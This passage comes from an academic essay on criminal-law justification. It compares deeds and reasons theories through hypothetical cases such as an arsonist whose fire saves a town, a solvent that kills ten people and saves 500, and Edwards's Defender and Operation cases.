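The rule against resisting justified force also fails when two people attack each other at the same moment. Westen imagines a man and a woman, armed enemies who meet by chance and both decide to shoot. If her attack is wrongful, he may defend himself. But then his attack is not wrongful, so she cannot claim to be defending herself against a wrongful attack. The same reasoning applies with the roles reversed, and nothing distinguishes the two enemies. *Mistake of fact in the objective theory of justification* argues that Fletcher's and Robinson's theories both lead to the contradiction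 that each party's conduct is both justified and unjustified. Westen avoids this contradiction by allowing both enemies to shoot, which means giving up Fletcher's claim that at most one party to a violent confrontation can be justified.

### The arsonist whose fire saves a town

Jack fits Westen's definition of unwitting justification. He intentionally harms Jane, and the harm is proportionate and necessary to prevent a greater evil, but he does not know this. Westen argues that Jack should be punished for attempted arson rather than arson.

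Westen's reasoning depends on the idea of an impossibility attempt, in which the agent does everything he thinks necessary to commit a crime but cannot succeed because of a fact he does not know. Jack thought he was burning a field for no good reason, but because the forest fire was coming, burning it was beneficial on balance. He tried to cause an unjustified harm and, in Westen's view, failed.

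The choice of charge can affect Jack's sentence as well as Jill's, and criminal theorists disagree about whether failed attempts should carry lighter penalties. Some believe people deserve more punishment when they cause harm, which makes desert depend partly on luck. Others believe desert depends only on what a person tries to do, but they struggle to explain why nearly every legal system takes results into account.

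Westen finds a third view in Plato's *Laws*. A man who tries to murder someone and fails deserves the same punishment as a successful murderer. Society should still punish him less, because people are rightly relieved that the victim survived, and the punishment should express that relief. The reduction is not a reward for anything the offender did. Westen applies the same reasoning to Jack. Anyone who knew the forest fire was coming would have wanted somebody to burn the field, so the town has reason to be relieved that Jack did.

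Westen thinks it is enough that society has no reason to regret the outcome, so his argument does not depend on relief. He changes the trolley case so that a mother diverts the trolley to kill an enemy and only later learns that she has saved her own child. He argues that if we would not regret the death when a parent knowingly caused it to save a child, we should not regret it here, and that the mother is guilty only of attempted murder.

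Regret can support the opposite verdict. In another of Westen's cases, a bomber crew of five is about to destroy a military target, which will save 100 civilians but kill five villagers. The villagers, unaware of the danger, shoot down the aircraft because an earlier bomb killed some animals. Westen is inclined to think that villagers who understood the danger could have fired in self-defence. But the crew and the civilians die, making 105 deaths instead of five, and he accepts that society may regret this enough to punish the unwitting villagers for the completed crime.

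Westen's argument is better at explaining why Jack should receive a lighter sentence than at showing that he was justified. A reasons theorist could hold that Jack acted without justification and still punish him less because the town survived. Steinhoff accepts that if the law defined murder as killing someone who has a right not to be killed, it could convict Jill of only attempted murder. He also doubts that people would feel entirely as Westen assumes, since they might regret a malicious killing even if it happened to save someone.

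### Reckless agents and the gap between offences

Unlike Jack and Jill, who intended harm, the solvent company in variant 1, where nobody could have known about the parasite, only took a risk. In Westen's view, a person is still guilty of a moral attempt if he recklessly disregards other people's interests and his conduct would violate those interests if the facts were as he believed. The company meets this description because it believed that it was causing ten expected deaths for profit.

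Most American jurisdictions, however, confine attempt to people who act with purpose or knowledge, a restriction Westen attributes to administrative convenience. Colorado's statute is broader, since it requires only the kind of culpability needed for the completed crime. Westen says many other jurisdictions punish reckless but otherwise harmless conduct as reckless endangerment.

Such a law is harder to use against the company in variant 1 than this suggests. Recklessness requires an unjustified risk. If a deeds theorist argues that the 500 rescues justified the risk and so prevent a manslaughter conviction, they should also prevent a conviction for endangerment. The company would then escape both convictions because of a benefit it knew nothing about, and in most places it would escape conviction for attempt because it was merely reckless. The endangerment charge would succeed only if the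 court counted the benefits known to the company, or those supported by the available evidence, instead of every benefit that followed.

A prosecutor could argue instead that the company knew it would kill somebody. If ten deaths are expected and the risks to different people are independent, the chance that nobody dies is about 1 in 22,000. But courts might not treat near certainty about an unidentified victim as knowledge, and the argument would fail against a company that exposed only a few hundred people.

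If we assess the balance on the evidence available at the time, the company in variant 1 was never justified, so the gap disappears. Westen's attempt charge depends on what the agent believed, so it would not apply to a company that knew the solvent would save 500 people and sold it only for the money. That company did not believe it was doing more harm than good, and its only fault was its motive.

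### Steinhoff's objections

Westen and Steinhoff disagree about people like Jill. Steinhoff holds that an agent is justified only if the facts favour the act and she knows that they do. Some of his objections to leaving out the knowledge requirement are much stronger than others.

One objection appeals to ordinary language. Suppose that a man jumps from a window to crush Steinhoff, who happens to open his umbrella against the rain at that moment and so wards him off. Hardly anyone would say that Steinhoff had defended himself. Westen replies that lawyers need not follow everyday usage, and that "self-defence" can be a technical term for necessary and proportionate protection against a wrong. This seems right, because what "defend" usually implies cannot settle how lawmakers should treat someone like Jill.

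Steinhoff also argues that a deeds theorist must acquit Jill entirely, because her shooting Earl and her attempt to murder him are the same act, and one act cannot be both justified and unjustified. Westen replies that justification applies to harms, not attempts, and that an attempt is a crime of intention, complete once the agent acts on an intention to do something unjustified.

Westen says that a justified attempt is impossible, and Steinhoff offers a counterexample. A villain will destroy New York unless Kevin makes a serious attempt to steal a Matisse, but will also destroy it if Kevin succeeds. Kevin readdresses the envelope containing the painting to his own house and hopes that someone will intercept it. Steinhoff concludes that Kevin's attempt was justified. Westen replies that, given the threat, what Kevin intended was not wrong, so Kevin is not guilty of attempting an unjustified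 theft.

Steinhoff then points to Bob, who tries to steal the Matisse for himself, unaware that Hong Kong faces a similar threat. Kevin and Bob both intend to steal the painting, but only Bob seems to deserve punishment. Westen explains the difference in a footnote, although Steinhoff complains that he never does. Attempt requires a guilty state of mind about the lack of justification, and Kevin believed he was justified while Bob did not. A deeds theorist can therefore punish Bob and Jill consistently, but only by treating their beliefs as decisive for attempt but irrelevant to justification.

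Steinhoff thinks the most serious objection to the deeds theory is that it makes self-defence almost impossible to justify. If only the facts matter, Jill did not need to kill Earl, because a shot at exactly the right time and angle would have hit Earl's bullet in mid-air and saved his rival. Nobody could have known how to fire that shot, but on a purely factual theory this should not matter. In *The indispensable mental element of justification*, Steinhoff (2020) extends the argument to war. There would always be some alternative to fighting, since someone could in principle telephone an aggressive dictator and frighten him into negotiating by reciting all his secrets.

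Westen answers that we should judge necessity by the probabilities at the time the agent acted, and ask which milder act she was likely to accomplish given her abilities. Steinhoff replies with the example of a heavyweight boxer who has an irrational fear of very small people. The boxer has shot dead every small person who has attacked him, so he is very unlikely to do anything milder next time, but this does not make another shooting necessary. If we ask instead what an agent is physically able to do, Jill's miraculous shot becomes relevant again, because she is physically able to fire it.

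A better test is what the agent could reliably achieve if she tried, using the information available to her. The boxer could reliably knock his attacker down, while Jill could not reliably hit a bullet. This test accounts for Steinhoff's examples, but a deeds theorist who adopts it must give up the view that the facts alone determine whether an act is justified.

In Steinhoff's last objection, which leads to the same point, a man asks whether he may shoot at random into a full theatre. On a purely factual deeds theory, the answer depends on whom he will hit. Westen insists that he and Steinhoff would both warn the man against attempting any killing that the man believes, or should realise, is unjustified. Steinhoff replies that this warning concerns what would make the man guilty, not what he may do. Steinhoff has the stronger argument here, but a deeds theorist who relies on the available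 evidence can answer no, because shooting into a crowd is overwhelmingly likely to kill innocent people.

Steinhoff anticipates an appeal to probabilities and asks why someone who excludes mental states from justification should use probabilities at all. The answer is that people have to decide before they know the outcome, and much the same concern for guidance motivates his own theory. He goes further, arguing that because people must take reasonable precautions, an agent is justified only if they reasonably believe that the conditions of justification are met.

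The difference matters in variant 2 of the solvent case, where published research showed the benefit but the company had not read it. Steinhoff would deny that the company was justified, while a deeds theorist who counted all published evidence would disagree. They would not disagree about companies that knew of the benefit, because Steinhoff thinks that knowledge is enough, even without a good motive.

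### Permissibility and intention in ethics

Moral philosophers have had a similar debate without the complications of attempt law. Judith Jarvis Thomson, in *Self-Defense* (1991), imagined a wartime pilot who is ordered to bomb a town with a munitions factory and a children's hospital, and who asks whether he may do so. Thomson thought it would be very odd to tell him that he may if he intends to destroy the factory but not if he intends to kill the children. To find out what is permissible, he should examine the situation, including the factory's importance and the likely number of deaths, and not his own motives. Whether he would be a bad person for dropping the bombs is a separate question.

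The same reasoning applies to benefits. Suppose only one surgeon can save a patient, and he cares about nothing but the fee. If his motive made the operation impermissible, he would have to let the patient die, which few people would accept. Likewise, if a company knows its solvent will save 500 people, it would be strange to forbid the sale and let them die just because the directors want to get rich.

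In *Moral Dimensions* (2008), T. M. Scanlon largely agrees with Thomson and explains why motives still seem so important. He separates an act's permissibility from its meaning, which is the significance of the agent's willingness to do it for the reasons he has. The greedy surgeon is permitted to operate, but his greed gives the patient reason to think less of their relationship.

Scanlon allows exceptions because sometimes the attitude that an act expresses helps to make it wrong, as in racial discrimination. An agent's aims can also help us predict what he will do next. A company that cares only about profit may be slow to withdraw its solvent when new dangers appear, which would raise the expected number of deaths. A deeds theorist can consider such a motive because it affects the balance of harm and benefit.

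Matthew Hanser, in *Permissibility and Practical Inference* (2005), resisted the conclusion that intentions are irrelevant by comparing action with belief. Someone may have excellent evidence that it will rain but believe it only because of a horoscope. Although his evidence justifies the belief, he is not justified in holding it on that basis. Similarly, an agent may do something that is permissible for him to do, yet fail to act permissibly because of his reasons for doing it. Hanser can therefore agree that the pilot should look at the town when deciding what to do, and still consider the pilot's reasons when judging what the pilot did.

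Thomson is convincing about what the pilot should consider before he acts, but Hanser is right that her argument leaves open how we should assess his conduct afterwards. A deeds theorist can reply that the later assessment concerns the pilot's blameworthiness. She then needs a separate reason to think that his motives affect his blameworthiness and not the permissibility of his act, because the pilot's question does not provide one.

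Douglas Husak objected to this view in *The Costs to Criminal Theory of Supposing that Intentions are Irrelevant to Permissibility* (2009), arguing that accepting it would create serious problems for criminal theory. Many offences depend on intention. Entering a building as a trespasser is often a minor matter, for example, but entering it with intent to steal is burglary. If intentions never affect what is permissible, it is hard to explain why the law treats the burglar's entry as a much more serious wrong.

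A deeds theorist can answer part of this objection with Scanlon's point about prediction, since a man who enters to steal is more likely to steal. But that answer does not work for Jack once his fire has saved the town. If burning the field was permissible, convicting Jack of attempted arson, as Westen proposes, punishes him for a permissible act because of what he believed at the time.

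## Testing the reasons: must the agent act for the benefit?

A reasons theorist can hold Jack guilty of arson itself, because he burned Jane's field out of malice and not to save the town. But the town is equally safe whatever Jack was thinking, so the theorist has to explain why his reasons matter and which reasons would have been good enough.

### Fletcher's argument from privilege

George Fletcher defends a reasons theory in his encyclopedia entry *Justification*. On his account, someone who justifiably injures an attacker does what the law generally prohibits, but is privileged to do it because he has a good reason to violate the prohibition. Fletcher argues that nobody can have such a reason, or act on it, without knowing the facts that supply it. He therefore concludes that the patient who angrily hits his doctor, unaware that the doctor is about to kill him, is not justified.

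A deeds theorist can object that facts unknown to a defendant often help him. A man who shoots a corpse is not guilty of homicide, even if he believed the person was alive. Fletcher answers that the law of homicide prohibits killing a human being, so this man has not violated it and has nothing to justify. Someone who kills an attacker has violated it, and Fletcher takes our regret at the attacker's death as a sign that the killing needs a justification.

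His answer depends on separating what the law prohibits from what justifies a violation, and he admits that people disagree about where to draw the line. In *Justification* he suggests that a patient's consent removes the harm of an operation, so there is nothing to justify, while consent to a sadomasochistic beating may be only a good reason for inflicting a harm that still occurs. On his theory, a surgeon could presumably rely on consent she did not know about, but a person who gave such a beating could not.

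The argument also relies on an ambiguity in "having a reason". The patient had a normative reason to hit the doctor, because the doctor's attack counted in favour of it, but this was not his motivating reason. Fletcher needs to show that a justification requires both kinds of reason, which a deeds theorist will deny.

Legal tradition gives Fletcher some support. The eighteenth-century jurist William Blackstone described one class of justified killings as "committed for the advancement of public justice". The word "for" suggests that the public benefit must be the killer's purpose, although it could also refer to the killing's effect. Thorburn (2008), in *Justifications, Powers, and Authority*, observes that criminal prohibitions specify means, such as killing or taking property, while justifications specify ends, such as defending oneself or making an arrest. Courts therefore ask whether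 the defendant was pursuing the end. Some American jurisdictions require a defendant who pleads necessity to have acted mainly for the justifying reason, but Canadian law does not.

Thorburn illustrates the traditional rule with one of Robinson's examples, drawn from a real case. A thief steals a bag for gain, finds a bomb in it and hands it to the police. If he had not stolen it, the bomb would almost certainly have killed many people. He still cannot plead necessity, because he did not take the bag to save anyone. Robinson thinks this result shows that the law should drop its requirement about reasons, so a reasons theorist cannot defend the requirement just by pointing out that the law contains it.

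### Gardner's condition: an undefeated reason

The legal philosopher John Gardner offers a fuller argument in *Justifications and Reasons* (1996). He agrees with Robinson that normative reasons exist mainly to guide what people do, not why they do it. But a reason can guide someone's action only by motivating him. Gardner concludes that people should always act for some undefeated reason, because this makes them more likely to do what they ought to. A permissible reason is undefeated if it belongs to a set of permissible reasons that together weigh at least as much as the reasons against the act. On Gardner's view, an agent is justified only if he acts for at least one undefeated reason.

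In a brief restatement of *Justifications and Reasons*, Gardner describes someone choosing between mowing the lawn and finishing a paper. Suppose the case for staying in to write has a weight of 5. The good weather is a reason of weight 2 for mowing, the long grass adds 3 and the exercise adds 2. The reasons for mowing total 7, so all three are undefeated. If he mows simply because it is a nice day, he is justified, although that reason weighs only 2 and he never thought about the others. He would not be justified if he mowed at daybreak to annoy neighbours who did not deserve it, because annoying them was never a reason to mow.

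Gardner distinguishes being justified from deserving credit, and he allows that acting for a banal reason may be enough for justification. The law is stricter because a criminal prohibition turns nearly every reason for the prohibited act into an excluded reason, which a person may not act on however weighty it is. Defences such as self-defence make a few of these reasons permissible again. A woman who shoots a murderous attacker to save her life acts for a permissible reason. If she shoots him only to inherit his house, her reason remains excluded, and she has no justification even though he was attacking her.

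Gardner also holds that harmful side effects count against an act even if nobody intended them, while a benefit counts in its favour only if the agent intended it. So the ten deaths count against the solvent company, but the 500 rescues would count for it only if it sold the solvent in order to achieve them. His explanation is that nobody can act for a reason *against* what he is doing. The company could have acted for the rescues, but no company could act for the deaths, so we cannot disregard the deaths on the ground that it did not act for them.

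Gardner uses his account to answer two of Robinson's arguments. Robinson wants justifications to guide the public's conduct, but Gardner replies that a permission is not a reason for doing anything. The law of self-defence lets people act on a reason they already have. Robinson also argues that the state should not punish conduct that prevents more harm than it causes. Gardner thinks Robinson misreads John Stuart Mill's harm principle, which protects harmless ways of life that other people dislike. Burning someone's field is harmful, so the principle allows the law to make toleration depend on why Jack did it.

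These replies show that the law may consider an agent's reasons, but not that it must. Gardner's main argument is that people who act in self-defence prevent harm more reliably than people who act from spite. That is good advice for someone deciding what to do, but a court trying a spiteful person already knows whether she prevented harm on this occasion. The unreliability of her motives is a reason to think badly of her, and a deeds theorist can say it affects only her culpability.

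### Simester's condition: a sufficient reason

Edwards (2023), in *Justification and Motivation*, starts from the premise that an agent who is justified in doing something cannot be culpable for doing it. Gardner and the criminal law theorist Andrew Simester both accept this. Edwards counts an agent as culpable if her act shows insufficient concern for the people it affects. It does so if their interests had too little influence on her reasoning.

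In Edwards's case Defender 1, someone kills a rival to get a lucrative promotion. Unknown to her, the killing saves many innocent people. If it saves enough, she has an undefeated normative reason to kill. But she treats a promotion as worth more than a life, and the people she saves play no part in her reasoning. Edwards infers that she is culpable and therefore not justified, and concludes that the deeds theory is false.

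Defender 1 is a weaker objection to a deeds theorist who relies on the available evidence. If nobody could have known that the killing would save anyone, such a theorist, like a reasons theorist, denies that it was justified. The two theories disagree only if we change the case, for example by supposing that the killer knew about the lives at stake and did not care. The evidence then favours the killing, but she still seems culpable.

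Defender 2, which Edwards borrows from Simester, is a case against Gardner. An attacker wants to push a woman aside and kill the person behind her, who she does not know is there. She kills the attacker to avoid being pushed. Avoiding a push is far too weak a reason for killing on its own, but together with saving the other person's life it outweighs the reason to spare the attacker. Her reason is therefore undefeated, like the good weather in the lawn example. She is justified under Gardner's condition, but only because she saved a life without knowing it.

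The same thing can happen in variant 1 of the solvent case, where nobody could have known about the parasite. If profit is a permissible reason for selling a solvent, it belongs to a set of reasons that includes the 500 rescues and outweighs the ten deaths. A company that sold purely for profit would then act for an undefeated reason. This fits badly with Gardner's claim that only intended benefits count in an act's favour, because the unintended rescues make the profit motive acceptable.

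Gardner could try to avoid this result by excluding more reasons. Edwards assumes that the law permits people to use force for any defensive purpose, including avoiding a push. Gardner could say that the law permits *lethal* force only for weightier purposes, such as preventing death or serious injury, which would exclude the woman's reason. But the obvious ground for excluding her reason is that it is too weak to justify a killing by itself, which is Simester's point.

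Simester requires the agent to act for a sufficient reason, meaning a permissible reason that alone weighs at least as much as the reasons against the act. Avoiding a push does not meet this condition, and neither does profit in the solvent case. Simester seems to apply the full condition only to intended harms and to ask less of agents who merely foresee harm.

Simester's condition raises a problem when people act for several reasons at once. Suppose a company knows its product will kill ten people but releases it because it will save six from one disease and six from another. If we count these as separate reasons, neither is enough to justify the release, although together they outweigh the deaths. Simester could treat saving all twelve as a single reason. He would then need a rule about which reasons an agent may combine, and the rule would have to depend on what moved the agent. Otherwise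 the woman in Defender 2 could combine avoiding the push with saving a life she knew nothing about.

### The operation cases

Edwards argues that even Simester's condition is too weak. In Operation 1, a doctor operates on a patient who would otherwise soon die. She takes every step she should to check that the operation is medically recommended and that the patient consents, and she has adequate evidence of both. But the patient does not consent, so prolonging his life is an excluded reason for operating, although she reasonably believes she may act on it. Operation 3 is the same except that the patient does consent, and everyone agrees that the doctor is justified.

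In the counterexample, Operation 2, the doctor thinks that prolonging the patient's life is reason enough to operate whether or not he consents, so she doesn't take the steps she should to find out whether he does. He does consent, and the operation succeeds. She acts for a sufficient reason, so both Gardner and Simester must call her justified. But she gives no weight to the patient's right to decide, and Edwards concludes that she is culpable.

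One could reply that because the patient consented, the doctor did nothing wrong and so has nothing to be culpable for. Edwards answers that any operation harms the body and so needs a justification even when the patient agrees to it. Fletcher's view of consent in *Justification* implies the opposite. If consent removes the harm, the doctor in Operation 2 resembles the man who shoots a corpse, and the case cannot test a theory of justification.

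A case that does not involve consent avoids this difficulty. Suppose a forest fire threatens some empty houses, and a neighbour burns Jane's field to save them. He would have burned it even if farm workers had been asleep there, so he does not check whether anyone is there, but the field is in fact empty. Saving the houses is a sufficient reason to burn an empty field, so he meets Simester's condition, yet he shows no concern for anyone who might have been in it. Edwards's objection therefore still stands even if Fletcher is right about consent.

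### Edwards's three-part condition

On the view that Edwards defends, an agent is justified if and only if:

1. she acts for a certain reason;
2. that reason is an undefeated normative reason for what she does; and
3. she regards it as undefeated on reasonable grounds.

To meet the third requirement, the agent must have reasonable grounds for thinking that the fact she relies on is true, counts in favour of her act, and is neither excluded nor outweighed. The doctor in Operation 2 fails because she has no reasonable grounds for thinking that she may operate without consent. The woman in Defender 2 fails because she would have to undervalue her attacker's life to regard the push as a good enough reason.

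The table shows which agents are justified under each theory. The deeds theory is applied to the actual facts. The table is based on the assumptions that a promotion is an excluded reason for killing and that avoiding a push is not.

| Case | Deeds theory | Undefeated reason | Sufficient reason | Three-part condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defender 1: kills for promotion, unknowingly saves many | Yes | No | No | No |
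| Defender 2: kills to avoid a push, unknowingly saves one | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Defender 3: as Defender 2, but knows of the threat and is indifferent | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Operation 1: reasonable but false belief in consent | No | No | No | No |
| Operation 2: consent given, but the doctor does not care | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Operation 3: consent given and checked | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

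Defender 3 is a difficult case for Edwards himself. The woman knows that the attacker is about to kill the person behind her, so she knows that the reasons for killing the attacker outweigh the reasons against. She therefore seems to have reasonable grounds for regarding her own reason for killing him, avoiding the push, as undefeated. Edwards denies this, arguing that because she is indifferent to the other person's life, her grounds must be the same as in Defender 2, namely that the attacker's life matters no more than a push.

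A person can, however, rely on a fact in judging what she may do without being moved by it. Two women might each kill an attacker only to avoid being pushed, knowing that this will also save someone else. One would have killed him even if nobody else had been in danger. The other would then have let him push her, because she knows that a push does not justify killing. Only the first undervalues the attacker's life. The second seems to meet all three of Edwards's requirements, although she does not care about the person she saves. Simester's condition would still exclude her, since avoiding the push is not a sufficient reason to kill. So the two conditions can give different results for agents who know of a benefit but act for another reason.

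### Success that is not a fluke

Edwards supports his condition with a comparison to basketball. A player may shoot badly and score only because a gust of wind blows the ball through the hoop. Her success is not to her credit because it did not result from her skill. Edwards treats acting for reasons as an ability, like shooting. We use it successfully when we do what undefeated reasons favour, and competently when we respond to those reasons as we should. He thinks an act is justified only if its success results from the agent's competence.

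This explains why competence and success are not enough if they are unconnected. Suppose a woman reasonably believes that a man is about to stab her, and she knocks him down. His knife is a toy, but he is about to detonate a bomb she knows nothing about, so the facts favour knocking him down. Edwards accepts that such an act is permissible in the fact-relative, evidence-relative and belief-relative senses. Yet he denies that it is justified, because the woman does what the facts favour only by coincidence.

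The comparison also helps Edwards to explain why it is better to be justified than merely excused. On Edwards's account, a person with a justification has used her judgement successfully, while a person with only an excuse has failed without being at fault. The explanation cannot be that justified acts are permissible and excused acts are not, because it is better to have a good reason for going out in the rain without an umbrella, even though doing so without one is not impermissible.

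However, the basket counts even if the wind caused it. A deeds theorist can say that calling an act justified is like counting the basket, and that whether the agent deserves credit is a separate question. The comparison shows that we value skilful success more than lucky success, but not whether an act must succeed through skill to be justified.

### Must a justified agent be blameless?

Edwards's objections to the other theories depend largely on the premise that justified agents are not culpable. He assumes this as part of the ordinary idea of justification and does not argue for it, though he does mention a consideration in its favour for criminal courts. If culpable offenders should generally be liable, and a finding of justification means that the defendant is not liable, then courts should not find culpable people justified.

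A deeds theorist can reject the premise, as Westen does when he calls Jill's killing justified but would still convict her of attempt. But an attempt charge is not available against someone who kills only for a promotion, knowing that the killing will save many people. If that killing was justified, the deeds theorist has to let the killer go free despite her contempt for the victim, or find some fault in the deed itself.

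A reasons theorist who accepts the premise has to separate justification from permissibility. The woman who unknowingly stopped the bomber did nothing impermissible in any sense, yet on Edwards's view she had no justification. She does have an excuse. The killer in Defender 1 has neither a justification nor an excuse, and a court that convicts her of murder punishes her for something that was permissible in the fact-relative sense. A bystander who knew all the facts might have urged her to do it.

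In 2010 Gardner added a requirement that an agent is justified only if he would still have had an excuse had his reason turned out to be defeated. *Justification as Excuse Plus* (Edwards 2025) examines a theory on which justification consists of an undefeated reason plus whatever would have excused the agent without it. Edwards points out that everyone who is justified on this theory also meets the conditions for an excuse. If courts should acquit all and only those defendants who have a justification or an excuse, a court need only ask whether the defendant met the conditions for an excuse, and whether the facts favoured his act makes no difference to the verdict.

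On the deeds theory, by contrast, a defendant can win by showing either that the facts favoured his act or that he was not at fault. Dadson could rely on the thief's previous convictions even if he was wrong to shoot given what he knew, whereas those convictions would not give him a defence under the theory that Edwards examines.

The premise cannot settle the dispute, because a deeds theorist has no reason to accept it unless she already accepts a reasons theory. It is most plausible when "justified" means that a court should acquit, and less plausible when someone asks in advance what she may do, since, as Thomson argued, she does not answer that question by examining her own character.

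### Reasonable mistakes

Reasons theories have more trouble with agents who reasonably but wrongly believe that an act will do good. The officers who shot Stephen Waldorf acted to stop a man they believed to be armed and dangerous. If justification depends on acting on good grounds, they seem to have a strong claim to be justified.

Fletcher allows people who mistakenly believe they are acting in self-defence only an excuse. In *Justification* he argues that one person's belief, however reasonable, cannot create a right to injure an innocent person. The legal scholar Ghanayim notes that continental European law similarly distinguishes mistaken self-defence, which it calls "putative" defence, from actual self-defence.

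Gardner also says the mistaken agent is only excused, but for a different reason. He thinks most excuses depend on a justified belief or emotion. The officers' act was not justified, because Waldorf posed no threat, but their belief was justified if they had an undefeated reason for it and held it for that reason. This explains why the law has usually required such mistakes to be reasonable, since an unreasonable belief is not justified.

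For Edwards, the doctor in Operation 1 acts competently but fails. She meets his third requirement but not his second, because her reason for operating is excluded. In his 2025 paper, Edwards adds the example of a harmless man who rushes at someone, shouting and waving a samurai sword. The frightened person who kills him has an excuse but no justification. On the theory Edwards examines there, she should go free, just as she would if the attack had been real. Fletcher, Gardner and Edwards therefore all deny that she was justified, but Fletcher thinks she lacked a right against the victim, Gardner thinks she lacked a real reason for the act, and Edwards thinks she lacked success.

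The legal scholar Kent Greenawalt disagrees with all three. *Mistake of fact in the objective theory of justification* reports that he described people who misjudge the facts but still act in a morally praiseworthy way, and argued that such conduct is not wrong and must therefore be justified. Robinson replies that reasonable mistakes produce only an apparent justification. But Greenawalt has a good example in police arrests. Thorburn quotes his observation that common law writers universally call an arrest on probable cause justified. As far as Greenawalt knew, nobody said that the officer was merely excused if the suspect turned out to be innocent.

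A lucky guess raises the opposite problem. Under the English statute that Gardner discusses, an arrest was lawful if the officer reasonably suspected an offence or if the suspect had in fact committed one. Gardner thinks that an officer who acts on a correct hunch can be justified, because the fact he correctly guessed is his reason for acting. Edwards's third requirement excludes this officer unless a hunch can be reasonable grounds. The difference would matter if a company guessed without evidence that its solvent killed a parasite, sold it for that reason and happened to be right.

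Risky conduct makes the strict view of mistakes especially hard to defend. Suppose careful trials show that the solvent has a 90% chance of destroying the parasite, so that it can be expected to save 450 people and kill ten. The company releases it to save lives, but it does not work. Edwards says that Gardner and Simester regard such evidence as a reason to *believe* that one has a reason to act, not as a reason to act. On their view, the company would have at most an excuse because the solvent saved nobody, although the same decision would have been justified if the solvent had worked.

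We could say instead that the 90% chance was a reason to release the solvent, and that the company correctly acted on it. Gardner comes close to allowing this when he distinguishes reasons to try from reasons to succeed. Someone who cannot swim has a reason to rescue a drowning man but no reason to try, because trying would be pointless. A company with a 90% chance of success has a reason to try. If that chance is what justifies the release, the company remains justified even when the solvent fails, so the verdict no longer depends on luck. On Edwards's account, an agent cannot become justified through good luck but can still lose a justification through bad luck. For conduct that imposes risk, a reasons theorist should therefore use the evidence-relative standard too.

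### Who is entitled to decide

Thorburn argues that both theories overlook whether the agent had the authority to act. Suppose a prison official punishes an offender before a court has passed sentence. She inflicts exactly the punishment that the court later chooses, and acts only to see justice done. The law treats her as a vigilante despite her good reasons and the identical result. Likewise, police generally need a warrant to search a home, even if a magistrate would certainly have granted one.

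Thorburn concludes that conduct is legally justified only if the right person has validly decided that it is. One person may decide and another act, as when a ship's captain tells the crew to throw passengers' property overboard in a storm, or the same person may do both, as when a citizen defends herself. In Thorburn's view, a court should then ask whether the decision-maker had authority and decided reasonably, rather than decide afresh whether the act was best. This explains why the law accepts reasonable mistakes, since a decision-maker can use only the evidence available at the time.

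Deeds and reasons theorists can reply that they never meant to say who may decide. A deeds theorist can add that requiring warrants prevents abuses, so the harm of bypassing the system must also be weighed. Thorburn considers such explanations ad hoc. They also fail in the prison case if we suppose that nobody ever finds out and no abuse follows. Gardner has a better reply, because he can say that the law excludes the official's reasons for punishing until the court has passed sentence.

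Thorburn's account adds least in ordinary self-defence. He treats citizens who defend themselves as temporary public officials, but a woman fighting off an attacker does not seem to be acting as an official. Saying that she validly decided to use force adds little to saying that she reasonably believed force was necessary and used it to defend herself.

It adds much more when someone has time to ask permission. Fletcher makes a related point in *Justification* about a citizen who thinks the Alaska oil pipeline endangers the environment and considers blowing it up. Even if some judges would agree that the explosion was the lesser evil, Fletcher thinks the law should generally allow such choices only in an emergency. Otherwise private people could overrule the legislature whenever they weighed the harms and benefits differently.

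The solvent company is in a similar position. It exposes a million people to a risk of death, and Thorburn points out that justifications, unlike consent, always involve power over other people's affairs. Suppose the law requires a regulator's approval before anyone sells a new solvent, and the company sells without it. The company can show that its product saved 500 people, that the evidence predicted this, and that it acted to save them. On Thorburn's account, it still lacks a legal justification unless an emergency left no time to seek approval.

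## When the agent knows of the benefit but acts for profit

Few people who run dangerous businesses are like Jack and Jill, who mean to do harm and do not know what good will come of it. A large bus company knows that one of its buses will sooner or later kill a pedestrian, but this is a side effect that it does not want and gains nothing from. It also knows that thousands of people need its buses to get to work or to hospital, though it runs them for the fares and may not care about that benefit.

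Edwards distinguishes three things that might matter to justification: whether any facts favour the act, whether the agent is aware of them, and whether they explain why she acts. The company in variant 3 of the solvent case knows about the 500 rescues, but they do not explain why it acts, since it would have gone ahead without them.

### Aims and side effects

Edwards notes that Simester appears to require an agent to act for a sufficient reason only when she intends the wrong. A wrong, here, is an act such as injuring someone, which there is a serious reason not to do even if something else justifies it. If the agent merely foresees the wrong, she need only be aware that a sufficient reason for it exists. This company acts for profit, which is too weak a reason for causing ten deaths. But it merely foresees the deaths, and it knows that releasing the solvent will save 500 people, which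 is a sufficient reason, so on this rule it is justified.

Suppose instead that the company had learned which ten people have the enzyme deficiency, insured their lives, and released the fumes to kill them. The same ten people die and the same 500 survive, as the company knows in advance. It now intends the deaths, so it must act for a sufficient reason, and the insurance money is not one. Simester would therefore deny that it was justified.

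There is a good case for treating the two companies differently. An agent who intends a harm adjusts her conduct to make sure it happens, so it is natural to ask why she wants it. The ordinary solvent company would achieve its aim just as well if the fumes proved harmless. A stricter rule for side effects would also condemn a great deal of useful work. Bus drivers, anaesthetists and crane operators endanger people, and many work mainly for the wages. The stricter rule would require them to be moved by the good they do if the wages alone would not justify the danger.

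However, the distinction is hard to reconcile with Simester's reason for rejecting the deeds theory, which is that someone who does what the facts favour may still be culpable. Edwards accepts that the woman in Defender 3 is culpable, because she is indifferent to the person she knows she is saving. The company in variant 3 seems to reason the same way, since it would have accepted ten deaths for profit. If such indifference makes the woman culpable, it should make the company culpable too, and then awareness of the benefit cannot be enough to justify the company's conduct.

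Simester could reply that the company never had to choose between profit and ten lives with nothing else at stake, and that we should not blame it for what it would have done. But the woman never faced such a choice either, so this reply would also excuse her indifference.

The legal philosopher Alexander Sarch uses a pair of cases to test whether intention matters in itself. A mob boss pays Alan $5,000 to burn down a building before midnight. Alan sees a man, Victor, in the building and waits for him to leave, but finally lights the fire with Victor still inside, knowing he will die. Bobby receives the same sum to kill Victor by burning the building. Both men regret the death but decide that they need the money. Sarch thinks that Bobby, who intends the death, is at least slightly more culpable. Segev (2025), in *Motivating Reasons, Moral Culpability, and Criminal Law*, sees no difference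 in culpability, because both men ultimately act for the same reason.

Segev seems right about these two men. Each treats $5,000 as worth more than Victor's life, and Bobby has to aim at the death only because his boss's instructions happen to require it. The same is true of the two solvent companies, which would both let ten people die for money. The company with the insurance policies is more dangerous, since it would try again if the fumes failed to kill anyone. That is a good reason to restrain it, but it doesn't affect whether this release was justified.

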